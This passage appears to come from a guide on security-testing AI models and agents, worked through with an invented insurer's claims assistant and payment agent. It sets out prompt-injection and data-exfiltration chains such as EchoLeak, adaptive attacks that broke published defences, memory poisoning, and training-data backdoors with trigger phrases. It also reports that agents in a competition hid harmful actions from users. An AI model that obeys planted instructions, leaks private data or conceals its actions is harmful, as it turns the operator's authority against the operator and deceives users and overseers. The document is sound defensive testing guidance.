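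Testers then pair each attack with a detector, which is an automated check of the result. OWASP pairs a request for John's phone number with a search for any series of digits. At an insurer, this search would also flag every date and policy number. Planting a distinctive detail in an invented contract and searching for it gives fewer false alarms. The search could miss the detail if the model translates it or spells it out, so testers should also log which passages the software retrieved. Misleading advice has to be judged by a person or another model, and models' judgments are unreliable.

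Test attacks have to enter by the same route as real ones. The testers send direct attacks to the assistant's own interface, because sending them straight to the hosted model would bypass the insurer's filters. For indirect attacks, they log in as an employee with editing rights, save a document containing the hostile text and wait for the store to process it. Pasting the text into the prompt by hand would skip the software that extracts, splits and filters documents.

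If an attack fails, the testers vary it with synonyms, encodings or different formatting, which in effect tests whether the filters can be evaded. OWASP gives little weight to resistance to such variations, because free tools produce them and a determined attacker will keep trying. This resistance mainly stops casual attackers.

The testers also repeat each attack, since the model's answers vary. An attack that works in 2% of attempts has about an 82% chance of going unnoticed in ten runs and a 13% chance in a hundred. Attackers can also retry, so a success rate means little unless the report gives the number of attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where an automated attacker succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

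Whether the assistant fails the test depends on the severity of the harm and the likelihood of the attack. OWASP assumes that attackers know every published attack, so an attack is likely when the attacker can type to the assistant. The likelihood of an indirect attack depends on whether someone can plant text for the assistant to read without being noticed. An alert that staff act on quickly may make a risk acceptable. Testers should not dismiss a severe result just because it was rare.

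Finally, the testers check that the assistant still does its job. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes 60 tasks in which an agent comes across helpful instructions in outside content, such as a checkout page that asks it to log in first. Without a defence or an attack, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks. It completed 10% with a filter called PIGuard and none with Protect AI's detector, because the filters could not distinguish helpful instructions from hostile ones.

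Insurance documents contain many instructions, such as requests to send photographs within two weeks or obtain a second estimate. A filter that blocked them all might pass every attack test but leave the assistant useless. The insurer's testers should therefore run the same few hundred ordinary questions with each defence on and off.

### Testing retrieval one layer at a time

The policy assistant's search software splits each document into short passages and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The software also converts the policyholder's question into an embedding and returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to it. OWASP divides a system like this into five layers.

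| Layer | What the software does | Tests at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | Reads documents and extracts their text | Submit malformed and oversized files by every route; check whether text invisible to a human reader survives extraction |
| Indexing | Splits the text, computes embeddings and stores them | Delete a contract and check that its passages disappear from the index and any cache; try to rebuild text from a stolen copy of the embeddings |
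| Retrieval | Finds passages for a question | Search for one invented customer's contract with another's credentials; forge a document's author or date and see whether it ranks higher |
| Prompt assembly | Inserts the passages into the prompt | Check that the prompt labels them as outside text; try a passage that imitates the label |
| Output | Produces and displays the answer | Check whether a hostile passage changes the answer; check what links, images and code do in the reader's browser |

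Testing the layers separately shows why an attack failed. If a planted document has no effect, the model may have ignored it, or the software may have failed to index it or ranked it too low. OWASP recommends that testers confirm that the search returns the document before examining the model's response. They should also try documents that match the question poorly, since some systems rank results a second time and may bring up an unexpected passage.

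The retrieval layer must also enforce each user's permissions. If one policyholder asks about another's contract and the search returns a passage from it, OWASP counts this as a failure even if the model declines to reveal the passage, because the passage has already crossed the trust boundary.

By then, the insurer has sent one customer's data to an outside company on behalf of somebody with no right to it, and may have stored it in the wrong conversation's log. Only the model's tendency to refuse still protects the passage, and the policyholder can rephrase her question as often as she likes. Even a refusal can leak the secret, for example by saying that the assistant can't discuss her neighbour's flood claim.

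The testers can check this without the language model by querying the search software with one invented customer's credentials and looking for passages that belong to another. A single unauthorised passage proves the flaw. Ordinary access control, applied before the search returns anything, fixes it. Under the insurer's scope table, a failure counts only when a passage reaches a policyholder, so the testers should ask for a stricter rule.

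OWASP notes that many retrieval system failures are caused by faults in configuration or data handling, such as software not copying permissions from the original documents. A team that tests only with hostile prompts will probably miss these faults.

### EchoLeak

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows how failures at several layers combine. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal this data by sending one email. The attack had to pass a series of boundaries:

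1. **The input filter.** Microsoft used a classifier to catch injections. The researchers worded the email as instructions to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier let it through.
2. **Retrieval.** The email had sections on many workplace topics, so Copilot's search returned it for many different questions. A stranger's text then shared a prompt with the company's private files.
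3. **The model.** The email asked for the most sensitive information available, written into a web address. The model complied.
4. **The output filter.** Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but its filter missed an alternative way of writing them.
5. **The browser.** The researchers replaced the link with an image, which a browser fetches without a click. Copilot's page allowed images only from approved domains, but a Microsoft Teams service on one of those domains would fetch any address it received. The request took the data to the attacker's server.

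The email also included an instruction to its reader never to refer to the email, so Copilot left it out of the sources for its answer. "Zero-click" means that the victim did not have to open the email or click on anything. The victim still had to ask Copilot a question at some point (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*).

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details were published on 11 June under the identifier CVE-2025-32711. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US vulnerability database listed it at 7.5. Microsoft knew of no customer who had been attacked through the flaw.

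*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a precedent for the last steps, a flaw found in the same product in February 2024. A phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link, which the victim had to click. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, about six months before Aim Labs reported the version that needed no click.

Stricter rules in the browser would not stop every such leak. In ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, OpenAI's servers sent the request to the attacker's address, so the victim's employer might have seen no trace of it on its own network.

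The insurer's testers should test each boundary as if the earlier ones had failed, because stopping at the first one that holds would miss flaws behind it. For example, they can give the chat page a prepared answer containing an image hosted on their own server, then check whether the browser requests the image. This takes a few minutes, and the result doesn't depend on how the model happens to respond.

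### What garak and PyRIT automate

Two free tools automate much of the repetitive work. garak, from NVIDIA, works like a vulnerability scanner. It sends a model many known attacks, applies a detector to each answer and reports how often each attack succeeded. PyRIT, from Microsoft, is a library for building attacks. It can reword or encode a prompt, use a second model to hold a long conversation with the target, and score the replies.

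OWASP's September 2024 review of such tools lists both as testing direct injection but not indirect injection. Both have changed since then, so testers should check what the current versions cover. The tools also lack information about which facts in the claims manual are secret and which contracts each customer may read. Connecting a scanner directly to the hosted model also bypasses the document store and the insurer's filters.

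A clean scan may only show that the model's developer has seen the same attacks. Li and colleagues focused on slightly older models because they think many newer ones have probably been trained on the standard attack wording. Scans are still useful for comparing versions, because if an attack that used to fail now succeeds, something has got worse.

Researchers are also automating the search for new attacks. *PI-Hunter* (2026) describes AgentVigil, which looks for indirect injections by repeatedly altering attack templates and keeping those that work best. AgentVigil needs no access to the internals of the agent it tests.

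### Attacks designed for the defence

Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere measured how much testing with a fixed set of attacks can overstate a defence's security. They designed attacks for each of twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
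|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks parts of the prompt so that the model can tell trusted text from outside text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a specially optimised instruction to resist jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to follow only the user's part of the prompt | Every case tested |
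| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the user's instructions to those in data | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate model | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate model | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret word | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 95% |

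Each attack is a loop in which the attacker proposes candidate texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results and uses the best ones to propose more. In one version, a language model rewrites the candidates in a process modelled on evolution. In another, the model that writes the attacks also learns from its successes through reinforcement learning. Gradient methods, which work well on images, were less reliable because text changes in whole words rather than by small amounts.

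Some of the successful attacks were simple. For example, Prompt Sandwiching reminds the model of the user's task, so the attacker presented the harmful action as a step the task required. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks from a standard benchmark.

Human attackers did even better in an online competition that Nasr and colleagues ran with more than 500 participants. On a selection of the same cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. An audit that uses only automated tools would probably miss some of what a skilled person can find.

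These results come from tests with a strong attacker. Nasr and colleagues used a lot of computation, and against the filters their search had access to the detector's confidence score, which an outsider normally can't see. For MELON, the attack success rate was 76% when the attacker knew nothing about the defence. They also used different benchmarks for different defences, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. They still consider filters worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

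Each attack in the table came out of a long search, so a high rate there also doesn't mean that most individual attempts succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counted every attempt in a public competition. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent's final answer also gave the user no sign of it.

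No model withstood every attack, and successful attacks kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts. The participants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew which action they had to trigger, information a real outsider would rarely have. Newer models have replaced the 13 models tested. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organisers repeated the competition several times up to August 2026, then ran a bug bounty on agents in commercial use.

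Designing an attack for a specific defence used to take an expert, but this is changing. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* reports that coding assistants such as Claude Code can read a defence's source code, work out its assumptions and write attacks tailored to it. On three defences, this raised attackers' success rates by up to 50–60%. The insurer could reasonably give its testers the filter's code and a few days with such an assistant.

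### Defences by design

Unlike the twelve defences, CaMeL prevents hostile text from reaching a model that chooses actions. Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published it in 2025, and five of its ten designers also worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how the CaMeL design works. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that fixes which tools the agent may use and in what order. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks each tool call against the owner's policies.

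Suppose a policyholder asks to be emailed a summary of her contract. The first model writes a program that fetches the contract, has the second model summarise it and sends her the result. If the contract contains a hidden instruction to send a copy to a stranger, only the second model reads it, and that model can't send email. The instruction could spoil the summary but could not make the program send another email.

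Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack and blocked every injection on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. An undefended agent completed 84%. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

How much these defenses reduce task completion depends on the tasks. According to Li and colleagues, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after seeing new information. All 60 of their own tasks do. On those, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed no tasks with any of the four models they report in detail. Progent, which limits the tools an agent may use at each step, cut GPT-4o's completion rate from 53% to 7%.

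Li and colleagues thought MetaSecAlign offered the best balance of usefulness and security, with 55% of tasks completed and 9% of attacks successful. But they used only one generic attack. Nasr and colleagues had already broken the same defence in 96% of cases with an adaptive attack, so the first result alone is a poor basis for choosing a defence.

Design-level defences may also fail against attackers who adapt. Narisetty and colleagues warn that most of the evidence for these defences comes from fixed attack sets, as it once did for the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. Narisetty's team tried an adaptive attack on Progent, using a small open model. Progent had reduced the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

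This evidence is encouraging but weak, as they acknowledge. They used a single handwritten template, and its gentler wording may have made the agent less likely to obey. Progent also cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* gives a reason for caution, since one of its three defences, DRIFT, also restricts the agent's plan.

Even a perfect version of CaMeL would not fully protect the insurer, because CaMeL secures actions and the policy assistant mostly produces text. A poisoned document could still make the assistant falsely tell a policyholder that she has flood cover. CaMeL's designers exclude such harms from its aims. The insurer would do better to control who can edit policy documents and to show the original clause beside each answer.

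The guarantee can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, and planted an instruction in a database. The coordinating agent did not obey the instruction but copied it into a request to another agent. The second agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed private data to the attacker.

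In a wider test, fixed attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with separate protection for each agent. The rate fell to zero when the agents passed instructions and data through separate channels. Protecting each agent separately reduced task completion on another benchmark by an average of 21.6 percentage points, though the drop was only 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

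The insurer has a similar connection, because its payment agent sends questions to the policy assistant. If the agent copies a sentence from a garage's estimate into a question, the assistant may treat the garage's words as the agent's. The testers can plant a harmless, recognisable sentence in an estimate and search the assistant's logs for it.

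## Testing agents that use tools and keep memory

A hijacked policy assistant can mislead a policyholder or leak a passage from someone else's contract. The payment agent reads the same kinds of untrusted text and can also spend the insurer's money. An attacker who hijacks the agent needs no stolen password, because the insurer has already authorized it to approve claims.

### The confused deputy

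Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes how a user destroyed billing records at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the billing records.

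The compiler let each user name a file to receive optional debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, which included writing to that directory, and let the compiler overwrite the records. The code that wrote the output was correct until the staff gave the compiler the extra permission.

Hardy blames the compiler's two sources of authority. It wrote statistics under its own authority and debugging output under the user's, but it couldn't tell the operating system which authority applied to a given file. Hardy's remedy is a capability, a reference that identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. Users would give the compiler a capability for their output file, and they could only give it capabilities they already held.

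An agent with tools is in a similar position. Allahbakhsh and colleagues describe untrusted text leading the agent to use its legitimate authority against its operator's intent. The insurer's logs would show an authorised agent making an authorised payment.

The insurer can adapt Hardy's remedy by giving the agent a separate permission for each claim, valid only for that claim and for payment to the policyholder's registered bank account. An instruction in a garage's estimate then can't send the money elsewhere. But the remedy is less effective for an agent than for a compiler, because Tymshare's programmers knew which authority each write should use and only lacked a way to express it. A language model can't reliably keep track of whose instruction it is following, so the agent may still misuse its permission, for example by paying the right policyholder for a claim the policy doesn't cover.

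### Private data, outside text and a way out

Agents are most likely to leak secrets when they can access private data, read text that an attacker can influence, and send data to the outside world. An instruction planted in that text can then make the agent find a secret and send it to the attacker. OWASP calls this combination the "lethal trifecta." The EchoLeak attack exploited it in Microsoft's Copilot, using an image address to send the data out.

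Testers can look for the combination in the inventory before they attack anything. Outward channels are the easiest part to overlook, since a search query, an image link or the reference line on a bank transfer can all carry data. The payment agent reads private claim files and garages' estimates, and it can write a payment reference. If the insurer's software generates the reference from the claim number instead, the agent can't use it to send data out.

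Removing one of the three elements protects secrets, but it doesn't prevent every harmful action. For example, an agent can still approve a false claim without leaking anything.

### Four layers to test

OWASP divides a penetration test of an agent into four layers.

| Layer | What testers look for | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Prompt injection, a hijacked goal, deceptive reasoning | Plant text in an estimate and see whether the agent tries to pay an uncovered claim |
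| Tool execution | Unauthorised calls, altered parameters, ways round validation | Ask the payment service directly for €501 |
| Infrastructure | Weak access controls, exposed credentials, poor key management, logs the agent can change | Try to delete a log entry with the agent's credentials |
| Communication between agents | Altered messages, false identities, misplaced trust | Send the policy assistant a message that falsely names the payment agent as its sender |

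Before attacking, the testers confirm that each control works on ordinary claims. They also cause faults by overfilling the model's prompt, making a tool return an error, or interrupting a task halfway. For example, if a payment goes through but its confirmation gets lost, the agent may try again and pay twice.

### How often agents obey planted text

The public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues provides some of the best evidence about the reasoning layer. The organisers wrote 41 scenarios: 18 for agents that call tools, 15 for coding agents and 8 for agents that operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard. In each scenario, the attacker controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email, a code comment or an advertisement on a web page. NIST, whose AI centre worked on the competition, also calls these attacks "agent hijacking".

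In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent took the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the final answer concealed the attack.

The published success rates count only attacks that met every criterion, so they understate how often agents took harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the other criteria in about half of those, for an overall rate of 8.5%. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 4.5, with an overall rate of 0.5%, took harmful actions in about 2% of attempts. The insurer loses money whether or not the agent mentions the payment, so its testers should count every wrongful payment.

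The success rate also depends on the denominator. Participants could try an attack and see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Successes made up 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on tool-calling agents, 3.1% on screen-operating agents and 2.5% on coding agents. These are averages, and rates varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was most vulnerable when it operated a screen, where 16.2% of attacks succeeded. Participants successfully attacked it at least once in all 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and Opus 4.5 in 13.

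The organisers then tried a selection of successful attacks on other models. Those that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Only 44 of the selected attacks had beaten Opus 4.5, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, attacks that have beaten a resistant model make a better starting set for testers. One template, which presented the task as a simulation with a fake control panel, worked with minor changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

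*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier competition in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attack attempts on 22 models. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, and direct ones 5.7%. When the goal was to make an agent take a prohibited action, the averages were 36.8% for indirect attacks and 4.2% for direct ones. Those models are now old, but the gap is a good reason to test documents and tool results more heavily than the chat box.

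### Rates in the developers' own reports

Developers also publish their own test results in system cards, documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, shows how much an attack's success depends on the agent's environment. According to VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

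Later models did much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports, citing the model's July 2026 system card, that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5's browser agent in 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who were allowed 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

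Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test it includes. It also notes a weakness with malicious instructions, which Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) describes as worse resistance to text that users paste in themselves. A claims handler who copies a garage's email into a chat may therefore face a different risk from one whose agent opens the email with a tool, so the insurer's testers should try both routes.

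These figures are encouraging, but an owner can't assume they apply to its own system. The browser result concerns Anthropic's software, and the insurer's agent has different tools and prompts. Even in the same software, zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true attack success rate of about 2% across similar scenarios. A fraud ring could also make far more than 15 attempts, for example by filing a hundred false claims.

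Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, discusses an assistant that withstood 6,000 attacks. He thinks training has made these attacks much harder, but still advises against deploying a system where an attack could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. The controls outside the model therefore need testing too.

### Calling the tools without the model

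To use a tool, an agent sends a request containing the tool's name and parameters, such as a claim number and an amount. OWASP advises testers to write such requests themselves and send them directly to the software that controls access.

At the insurer, the testers use the agent's credentials on the test ledger to request a €501 payment. They then try a payment to an unregistered account, a second payment on a settled claim, and two simultaneous payments of €300. They also send a request that falsely states that a handler has approved it. The payment service should refuse each of these, regardless of the agent's instructions.

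Testing the payment limit through the model would give much weaker evidence. If the testers ask the agent to pay €501 and it declines, the payment service may still have no limit, and the flaw stays hidden until someone finds a wording that gets the agent to pay. A direct request to the service clearly shows whether it enforces the limit, usually on the first try, and a developer can rerun the test after every change to the software.

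OWASP doesn't treat a rule that appears only in a system prompt as an enforced control, because the model may follow an attacker's text instead.

Reco, a security company, describes a test of a Salesforce sales agent whose prompt told it to treat customer records as data and never follow instructions in them. The testers planted a fake routing note in one record with instructions to look up an unrelated company's deals, and the agent ran the search. A prompt can reduce how often this happens, but preventing it requires the sales database to reject searches outside the account the agent is working on.

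Testers also check which credentials the agent uses. If the agent processes every claim through one account with broad permissions, the payment service can't identify which policyholder the agent is acting for or enforce a separate permission for each claim.

### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as one that searches a database or sends a message. The agent's software connects to the server, receives a list of tools with written descriptions, and gives the descriptions to the model. When the model chooses a tool, the software sends the model's request to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result.

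An MCP server can have the same flaws as other software, so OWASP advises testers to attack the implementation as well as the prompts. They check for SQL injection and for scripts that the server might pass into another user's browser. They also check for server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes the server fetch an address the attacker can't reach directly. For example, a tool that downloads a garage's estimate from a link might fetch a page from the insurer's private network.

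The server can also become a confused deputy. If it uses its own administrator account to query the claims database for every caller, any agent that can connect can read any claim. Testers can check for this by connecting with the least-privileged identity available and requesting a claim that belongs to someone else.

The tool descriptions also need checking, because they enter the prompt before the agent opens any document. If another company runs the server, it can change a description or replace the tool behind it. The insurer should record the descriptions and tool versions it has approved and have its software reject changes until someone has reviewed them. The testers can change one word of a description on a test server and see whether the agent's software detects the change.

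### Memory across sessions

Because the payment agent keeps notes, an attacker can plant an instruction long before it takes effect. A policyholder might submit a small, honest claim with a document that leads the agent to note that this customer's estimates need no further checks. Months later, the policyholder submits a false claim with nothing suspicious in its documents, and the agent approves it because of the note. A tester who examines only the second claim would see the bad decision but not its cause.

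Testers check for this by submitting the first claim, ending the session, and submitting the second claim in a new one. They then submit the same second claim for another invented policyholder with no planted note and compare the decisions. They also check whether the note affects other customers, how long it stays in memory, and whether deleting it removes every copy.

Memory can also distort test results. If an attack leaves a note in the agent's memory, later attacks may succeed because of it, or the agent may become more cautious about everything that follows. Testers therefore need to restore the memory to a known state before each run, except when they are testing memory itself.

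The strongest control is probably to limit what the agent can store. A note with fixed fields for the date, claim number and amount has no room for an instruction. If the insurer needs free text, each note should record which document it came from, and the payment service should never accept a note as evidence of approval.

### Attacks over many turns

An attacker can also spread an attack over many messages in one conversation, with each request going slightly further than the last. OWASP calls this a crescendo. The competition organised by Dziemian and colleagues didn't test such attacks, because each attacker had one planted text and the agent had one turn.

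In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested commercial models at Cisco with both single messages and longer conversations. The two kinds of test ranked the models differently and revealed different failures. An owner who chooses a model by its single-message results may therefore pick one that is weak in longer conversations.

At the insurer, a claim can involve weeks of correspondence. The testers can try to obtain the same wrongful payment with a single message and with a series of twenty, and record the point at which the agent agrees to it. They should also include a few long but honest conversations to see whether length alone makes the agent less reliable.

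### Delegation between agents

When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent must verify who sent the request and what the sender is authorized to do. For example, the payment agent queries the policy assistant about what a contract covers. If the assistant accepts any message that names the payment agent as its sender, a policyholder with access to the same interface could obtain answers meant only for that agent. The testers send a message with this false sender name from an ordinary policyholder's account, then alter a genuine message in transit and replay an old one. The assistant's software should reject all three before they reach the model.

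The assistant's answer can also carry harmful text back to the agent that asked. An employee who can edit a policy document but can't operate the payment tool could still influence a payment, because the assistant may repeat the edited text to an agent that can use the tool. The testers should trace a planted sentence from the document store to the payment request, since testing the two systems separately could miss the connection.

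### Human approval

Claims handlers decide on payments above €500, so an attacker may try to manipulate them through the agent. OWASP tells testers to try false urgency, confusing information and approval fatigue. Approval fatigue sets in when people have approved so many harmless requests that they stop reading them carefully.

A handler who catches every false claim in a ten-minute demonstration may miss several on a busy afternoon, so a realistic test puts invented false claims into the handlers' normal queue. Senior managers agree to the test beforehand, but the handlers don't know which claims are false. The testers measure how many false claims the handlers catch and how long they spend on each claim. The testers measure both at quiet times and after a long run of routine approvals.

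The approval screen should take the amount, the recipient and the contract terms directly from the insurer's databases and show the original estimate beside them. If it shows only the agent's summary, the handler depends on a model that the attacker may already have misled, and agents in the competition sometimes concealed what they had done. The insurer can also reduce the handler's fatigue by asking for approval only when a decision needs judgment.

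### From a planted estimate to a payment

Suppose a policyholder reports damage from a parking accident, which their contract excludes, and a dishonest garage supplies an estimate for €490. In text that is invisible on the printed page, the garage claims that a handler has confirmed the cover and tells the agent to pay immediately. It also asks the agent to note that this garage's estimates need no checking.

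| Step | What the attacker needs | Control that should stop it | How to test the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | The parser extracts the invisible text | The parser discards or flags text that a person can't see | Upload a harmless invisible sentence and search the extracted text for it |
| Prompt | The text reaches the agent | A separate model without tools fills in a fixed form, and only the form reaches the agent | Search the agent's prompt for the sentence |
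| Decision | The agent believes that a handler has confirmed cover | Ordinary software looks up handlers' decisions in a database the agent can't edit | Give the agent a false confirmation and check what the software records |
| Payment request | The payment service accepts €490 | The service requires a valid record of cover, as well as checking the limit and the recipient | Send the request directly, without such a record |
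| Memory | The agent stores the false note | Notes accept only fixed fields | Try to store a sentence with the agent's credentials |
| Afterwards | Nobody notices a series of such claims | An alert on unusual payments, based on logs the agent can't change | Run a series of false claims on the test ledger and time the response |

As with EchoLeak, the testers check each control as if the earlier ones had failed. They find a gap in the insurer's original design. The claim falls below the €500 limit, so payment depends only on the decision about cover. The agent consults the policy assistant, but both rely on a language model, and no independent control prevents the payment. For simple contracts, the insurer can write the exclusions as rules in ordinary software and have the payment service check them against facts the agent can't change. Where cover depends on interpreting the circumstances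 of an accident, the agent could still prepare the file, but a handler should make the payment.

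## Checking training data and models for poisoning and backdoors

An attacker can tamper with training months before exploiting the result, whereas hijacking the payment agent requires acting while a claim is open. At the insurer, a garage or a corrupt claims handler could tamper with training through the settled claims used to retrain the photo classifier.

### How poisoned examples get in

Language model developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. That text would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a collection developers often train on.

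Later stages of training use smaller datasets. Companies buy labelled data or pay contractors to write examples, and one of those contractors could be working for an attacker. Some developers also train on people's ratings of a model's answers, so a dishonest rater could reward bad answers whenever a certain phrase appears in the question. A downloaded model may already contain a backdoor, and whoever downloads it usually can't see its training data.

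*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* covers 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and three situations: malicious fine-tuning, careless data selection and deliberate contamination. The larger models were significantly more susceptible to poisoning and learned harmful behaviour from very little harmful data.

### How training ties a trigger to a behaviour

Suppose a corrupt handler at the insurer wants the classifier to label certain undamaged cars as severely damaged. The handler adds 200 photographs of undamaged cars with a small yellow sticker on the bumper and labels them "severe".

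The training algorithm can't fit these photographs by treating every smooth panel as damage, because thousands of correctly labeled photographs show smooth panels with the label "none". The sticker distinguishes the 200 photographs from the rest, so training strengthens a link between the sticker and "severe". On photographs without a sticker, the link has no effect and the classifier stays as accurate as before. The handler's accomplices then put the sticker on their own cars and file claims.

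A language model can acquire a backdoor in the same way. The trigger may be a phrase, a writing style or a topic, and the behaviour may be a fixed reply, insecure code or an answer to a request it would normally refuse.

### The 250-document experiment

Souly's team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether the success of a poisoning attack depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. Researchers used to measure poisoning this way, which made large models seem fairly safe because even 0.1% of their data is more text than most attackers could plant.

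The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, but some of the smaller models received half or double that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random and ran each combination three times.

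The researchers trained models to do something harmless, which was to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then had the trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. To test whether the attack worked, the researchers gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output, a measure of how unpredictable text is. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

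The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but did not succeed with 100. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and only 0.00016% for the largest.

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

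The result has limits. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and an attacker may need more examples to teach something complicated, such as sabotaging code only in one company's projects. The largest model tested is small by current standards. The researchers also didn't test whether the backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

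Some poisoning attacks may depend more on the percentage of examples that are poisoned than on their number. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack that made models more favourable to Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan. It worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with twice as many of each, which suggests that the percentage mattered for this attack. An auditor should therefore consider both the number and the percentage. A rule that limits each outside source to 1% of the data would still let one source supply a million documents in a set of 100 million.

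### Why a random check misses them

Suppose 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, and auditors read 100,000 chosen at random. Each poisoned document has a one in a thousand chance of being in the sample. The chance that none of the 250 is in the sample is 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 78%, so the auditors have about a 22% chance of seeing at least one. To raise that chance to 95%, they would have to read about 1.2 million documents.

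They would also have to recognise a poisoned page when they saw one. A page that breaks off into gibberish looks like many other damaged pages on the web, and they couldn't tell from a single example that 249 others share its trigger.

Sampling works better on the insurer's data. If the 200 stickered photographs are among 200,000, a random check of 2,000 has about an 87% chance of including at least one, and a reviewer can easily see that an undamaged car doesn't belong under "severe". Knowing where the photographs came from helps even more. If a complaint points to a handler who labelled 4,000 photographs, including the 200, the reviewer needs to check only about 60 of that handler's photographs for a 95% chance of including a stickered one.

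### Reviewing the data

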